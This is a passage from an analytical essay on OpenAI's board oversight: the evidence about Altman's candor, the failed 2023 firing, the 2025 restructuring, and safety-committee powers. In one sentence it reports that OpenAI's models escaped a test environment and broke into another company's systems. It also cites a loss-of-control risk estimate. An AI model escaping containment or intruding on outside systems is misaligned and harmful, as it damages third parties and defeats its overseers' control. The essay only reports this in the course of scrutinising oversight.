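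The incidents also need to be independent, but several share a source. Sutskever's memo and Murati's testimony about Kwon can't count as two separate reports of a lie, because he got the story from her. The two managers whose concerns Toner cited were presumably Sutskever and Murati. Sutskever also wrote in the memo that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and he didn't check it with anyone. Toner said on a podcast that Y Combinator had fired Altman. Paul Graham, who co-founded the incubator, has said that "fired" is the wrong word and that he had not wanted Altman to leave.

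Another problem is how the evidence was selected. A chief executive has thousands of conversations a year. If one in 200 accidentally leaves somebody with a false impression, even an honest executive will produce dozens of apparent lies over several years, and anyone who asks his unhappiest colleagues for screenshots will find them. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He seems to have been sincere, but he did not gather his examples at random. Musk's lawyers had even more reason to be selective.

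Rivalry explains less than OpenAI's lawyers suggested. Musk owns a competing AI company, and Murati and Sutskever have each founded one. But Sutskever wrote his memo in 2023, before Musk had sued and while he and Murati still worked at OpenAI. He now has a financial reason to favor OpenAI, since he still holds a stake that has grown in value and believed the company was probably paying his legal fees. Questioned by Eddy, he also recalled that the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic on the weekend after the firing, and that Toner was the most supportive. Those talks were brief and came after the vote, so they are weak evidence of why she voted to fire Altman.

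With the duplicates removed, a smaller pattern remains of people describing their own dealings with Altman. Murati alleged that he misstated the legal department's position on the safety review, and Sutskever alleged that he told Sutskever and Pachocki conflicting things. Directors who compared notes about Toner alleged that he gave one of them a false impression of another's view of her. Murati testified that he told people what they wanted to hear. That falls some way short of a plan to deceive, and it may be close to what Altman means by misunderstandings. But directors who depend on a chief executive for information are misinformed whether he is scheming or merely avoiding an awkward conversation, so McCauley's "real doubts" about trusting what he told them would be reasonable in either case. Calling his conduct deception would also require evidence that he meant to mislead.

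## Whether OpenAI's board can hold the company to its mission

Toner and McCauley's statement looked forward as well as back. They wanted the new directors to govern OpenAI in a way the prior board had tried to and could not. The statement gives only part of the reasoning, but with what McCauley later testified about directors' need for information, it runs roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI's structure lets the board put the mission ahead of business interests.
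2. AGI could change the world, so holding its developer accountable matters more than it would at an ordinary company.
3. The board can do this only if the chief executive tells it the truth.
4. The new board must therefore insist on candor and thorough oversight.

In March 2024, OpenAI's structure gave its directors the power to hold the company to its mission. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, holds nonprofit directors to largely the same duties as directors of ordinary companies. They must keep reasonably informed of material facts and put the corporation's interests before their own. Because OpenAI was a charity with a stated mission, its directors could accept a commercial loss to serve that mission. The duty to keep informed also gives the demand for candor a legal basis, but it counts against the prior board too, because that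 board acted without a full inquiry.

High stakes are a reason to hold directors accountable as well as managers. IAI's *We need to democratize AI* called it alarming that everyone was at the mercy of four board members who had explained themselves only "in the vaguest of terms". Toner and McCauley's statement does not address who should check the board. One answer under Delaware law is the state's attorney general, who represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. In OpenAI's case, the beneficiaries are all of humanity.

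The claim about truthfulness is too strong. The prior board learned much of what it knew about Altman from Sutskever and Murati, and directors can also question staff and auditors. But a board whose chief executive misleads it will tend to find things out late and by luck, which is enough to justify asking for candor. This also suggests that a board should set up ways to get information that don't depend on the chief executive.

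The argument also assumes that the board can enforce what it insists on. A chief executive who expects to be reinstated if fired has less reason to be candid with the board.

### Why the firing did not last

In November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's prior board voted to dismiss Altman, but he was back within five days. The board had the formal power to dismiss its chief executive but little effective power to make the dismissal last. It still had some effective power, because the settlement kept Altman off the board for a time and secured an investigation.

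One explanation is money. Fan and Nguyen, two law professors, recount the sequence in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025). A day after the firing, there were already reports that the board wanted Altman back because of pressure from investors and employees. On 20 November Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research lab there, and the employees wrote in their letter that Microsoft had assured them of "positions for all OpenAI employees". Workers who threaten to resign normally risk their income, but this offer removed much of that risk. Many employees also had a financial interest in OpenAI's growth and would have lost money if it collapsed. Microsoft had no vote on the firing under OpenAI's structure, but it could still hire the staff.

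Another explanation is that the directors accused Altman of a lack of candor but gave employees no example by which to judge the charge. The Mendocino Voice reported McCauley's testimony that she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup." This account is secondhand, but employees who heard nothing from the board had little information to weigh against such a claim.

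The board's silence cannot fully explain the staff revolt, because Sutskever and Murati both signed the letter even though the accusations had come largely from them. By Monday, even someone who believed every accusation could reasonably have preferred Altman's return to OpenAI's collapse. A detailed explanation on Friday might have kept the revolt from going that far, but the directors would have needed their witnesses to support it.

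Witnesses at the 2026 trial also accused the board of following bad legal advice. *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) reports that governance experts thought poor governance was the more likely cause. If the lawyers had told the directors to say little, following bad advice and staying silent would be the same mistake, but the directors still chose when to act and how much to investigate first.

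Which explanation is right matters for later boards. If the directors failed mainly because they explained nothing, a better-prepared board could fire a chief executive and make the dismissal last. If Microsoft's offer was decisive, even a well-documented dismissal might fail, because a rich competitor could make the same offer again. One episode isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Microsoft's offer probably made the employees' threat to leave credible, and the directors' silence made it easy for employees to join in.

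### From hope to regulation

By late May 2024 Toner and McCauley were no longer just hoping that the new board would do its job. Business Insider reported that in their Economist article they stood by Altman's dismissal and argued that AI companies can't be trusted to govern themselves and need outside regulation to hold them accountable. According to Kachwala, they listed Altman's return to the board, which they had not objected to in March, among the bad signs for OpenAI's "experiment in self-governance".

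The two positions are compatible, since someone can want a board to do its best until a regulator exists and still doubt that its best will be enough. But the article lowers the expectations behind the March statement. A skeptic could reply that Toner and McCauley were generalizing from a firing they had handled badly, and that their failure shows little about what competent directors could do. That is a fair objection to relying on one case, though even competent directors would have struggled to counter Microsoft's offer.

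Kachwala reported that Taylor and Summers agreed that AI requires effective regulation, so the disagreement was about whether OpenAI's own governance deserved confidence in the meantime. The new board could point to the measures it had announced in March, such as the stricter conflict-of-interest policy and the whistleblower hotline. Two days after the Economist article appeared, OpenAI also formed a safety and security committee led by directors.

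These measures respond to some of the prior board's complaints. A good conflict-of-interest policy should reveal something like Altman's position at the OpenAI Startup Fund, and a hotline lets employees reach directors without going through him. The measures improve the board's information more than its power, and none of them would have kept the staff from threatening to leave in 2023. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified at the trial that the directors who replaced the prior board lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

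How well a hotline works also depends on employees' confidence in using it. After OpenAI's safety-related firings in 2026, Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that outsiders still hear about safety incidents at AI labs only when the labs choose to disclose them. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings exposed the risks of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out, and so already has a view on the question.

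### Schizer's testimony

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified to the jury in Musk's lawsuit as an expert for Musk. He said that directors must serve a nonprofit with care, loyalty and fidelity to its purpose. They oversee the people who manage it, and one of their most important tasks is to choose and evaluate the chief executive. If they conclude that he is not advancing the mission, Schizer said, it is appropriate to discharge him.

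Musk's lawyer, Molo, then asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer said a board could not accept that conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He also said it was unacceptable for a chief executive not to give the board complete and reliable information. This is very close to Toner and McCauley's position.

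Schizer was not there to establish whether any of this had happened, and the first assumption conflicts with Murati's testimony. His criticism of OpenAI, unlike his general account of directors' duties, depends on Molo's facts. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, which he said was his usual consulting rate, and he estimated his total at $300,000 to $375,000.

On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer Randall Jackson pressed Schizer on his ignorance of AI technology and his inability to value the company's intellectual property. Schizer answered that he didn't need to know about AI to evaluate a nonprofit board's responsibilities. His inability to value the intellectual property was more relevant, because he had also testified that the nonprofit gave up significant value in Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 and in the 2025 restructuring without properly assessing what it got in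 return.

Jackson's main argument was that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion. He asked whether there was any part of its mission that OpenAI could not pursue for lack of money. Schizer replied that it could have had more. Jackson's question is a reasonable answer to the complaint about value, but it does not address the testimony about candor, because directors of a very rich nonprofit may still not know what its company is doing.

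### The structure since October 2025

OpenAI originally planned to take the nonprofit out of oversight of the business altogether. It changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, and in October 2025 both agreed not to object to a revised restructuring. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation. The conditions appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI. Several bear directly on what Toner and McCauley had asked for:

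- Only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and may not weigh stockholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.
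- Most of the company's directors must be independent, though the company's board decides who counts as independent.
- The company must report publicly each year on its progress toward the mission.

These terms narrow the power that Toner and McCauley described in their statement. The Foundation's directors still owe their duties to the mission. But at the company, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), profit now ranks below the mission only in safety and security decisions. The campaign, which had opposed OpenAI's original plan, regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover matters such as lobbying. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* also judged the new safeguards weaker than the nonprofit's former control, though it noted that OpenAI had a string of scandals under the old arrangement.

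The Foundation's control comes from a special class of stock, Class N, rather than its 26 percent stake. Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell the whole stake and still choose the board. It could also give up the Class N stock. The Foundation has a financial reason to favor growth, because OpenAI has granted it a warrant for significant additional shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain worried that this might bias the safety committee toward speed.

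### The Safety and Security Committee

When the restructuring went through, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Altman's firing was arguably an attempt by the nonprofit to do so, but it offers little evidence that the control was real.

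Kolter gave better evidence in May 2026, when he testified that his committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), which reported the testimony, welcomed it but noted that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted. A committee can delay a release without making employees choose between it and their chief executive, so this power may be much easier to use than the power to fire him.

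The campaign found no public evidence that the committee, made up of part-time directors, had its own staff. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems, and the campaigners could not tell whether the committee had known of earlier failures. OpenAI had also not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit Foundation a "grantmaking organization". That description omits the Foundation's other role, which is supposed to be overseeing the company's safety decisions, though he had been asked about safety research and may not have meant to describe oversight.

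In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. His appointment partly addresses Campbell's concern about safety experience.

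Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Toner and McCauley had reached a similar view of self-governance after leaving the board.

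His appointment also brought the number of Foundation directors who don't sit on the company's board to two, which the attorneys general had required within a year. The other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors serve on both boards. The California memorandum requires a "current" director besides Kolter, which might mean someone already on the board in October 2025. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard published a year after the agreement, still counts the requirement as met but calls it the bare minimum.

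### Who can remove the chief executive

The public conditions contain no rule on dismissing the chief executive. *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), from the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, reports that Schizer described such a rule in court papers from May 2026. Schizer wrote that bylaws adopted in October 2025 require the votes of two-thirds of the company's nonemployee directors to dismiss the chief executive. Before that, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The newsletter also reports that Altman would need only two directors besides himself to keep his job. That seems to count his own vote, which a rule limited to nonemployees would exclude.

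If the rule is as Schizer described it, the overlapping boards imply that the company will have eight nonemployee directors by late 2026, since Altman is the only employee among the nine. Firing him would then take six votes, and three directors could block it. This is a higher bar than a majority, but it would not have saved him in 2023, when all three nonemployee directors voted to remove him.

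The Foundation offers another route, because its board can replace company directors who refuse to act. The published conditions don't specify how many votes that takes. If a simple majority is enough, Kolter, Christiano and four directors who sit on both boards could replace the holdouts. The two independent seats could therefore be decisive in a close split, but they could do little against a united company board, whose members hold nine of the Foundation's 11 votes. The company's other shareholders also have some power. Not For Private Gain found that a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months, which might make a director hesitate to put the mission ahead of returns.

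In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) raised the same question about Anthropic, where an independent trust can appoint a majority of directors while the founders keep 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters. A separate trust avoids OpenAI's problem of directors supervising themselves, but it would not on its own stop employees from leaving to follow a dismissed founder.

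OpenAI's restructuring has not removed that danger either. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, saw little chance of another dramatic firing and thought the new directors were pressing the company harder to deliver returns to investors. That is a columnist's judgment, and directors who prepared and explained their case might do better than the prior board, but they would still need enough of the staff to stay.

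The attorneys general provide an outside check that the prior board lacked. California's attorney general can take disputes over the memorandum to court. He meets senior company executives quarterly and members of the Foundation's mission committee twice a year. He must receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or of the company's mission, and he can hire experts to review such changes at the Foundation's expense. But like the prior board, he depends heavily on what the company tells him. He agreed to the restructuring, according to the memorandum, "solely relying upon" information and representations that OpenAI had asserted were accurate.
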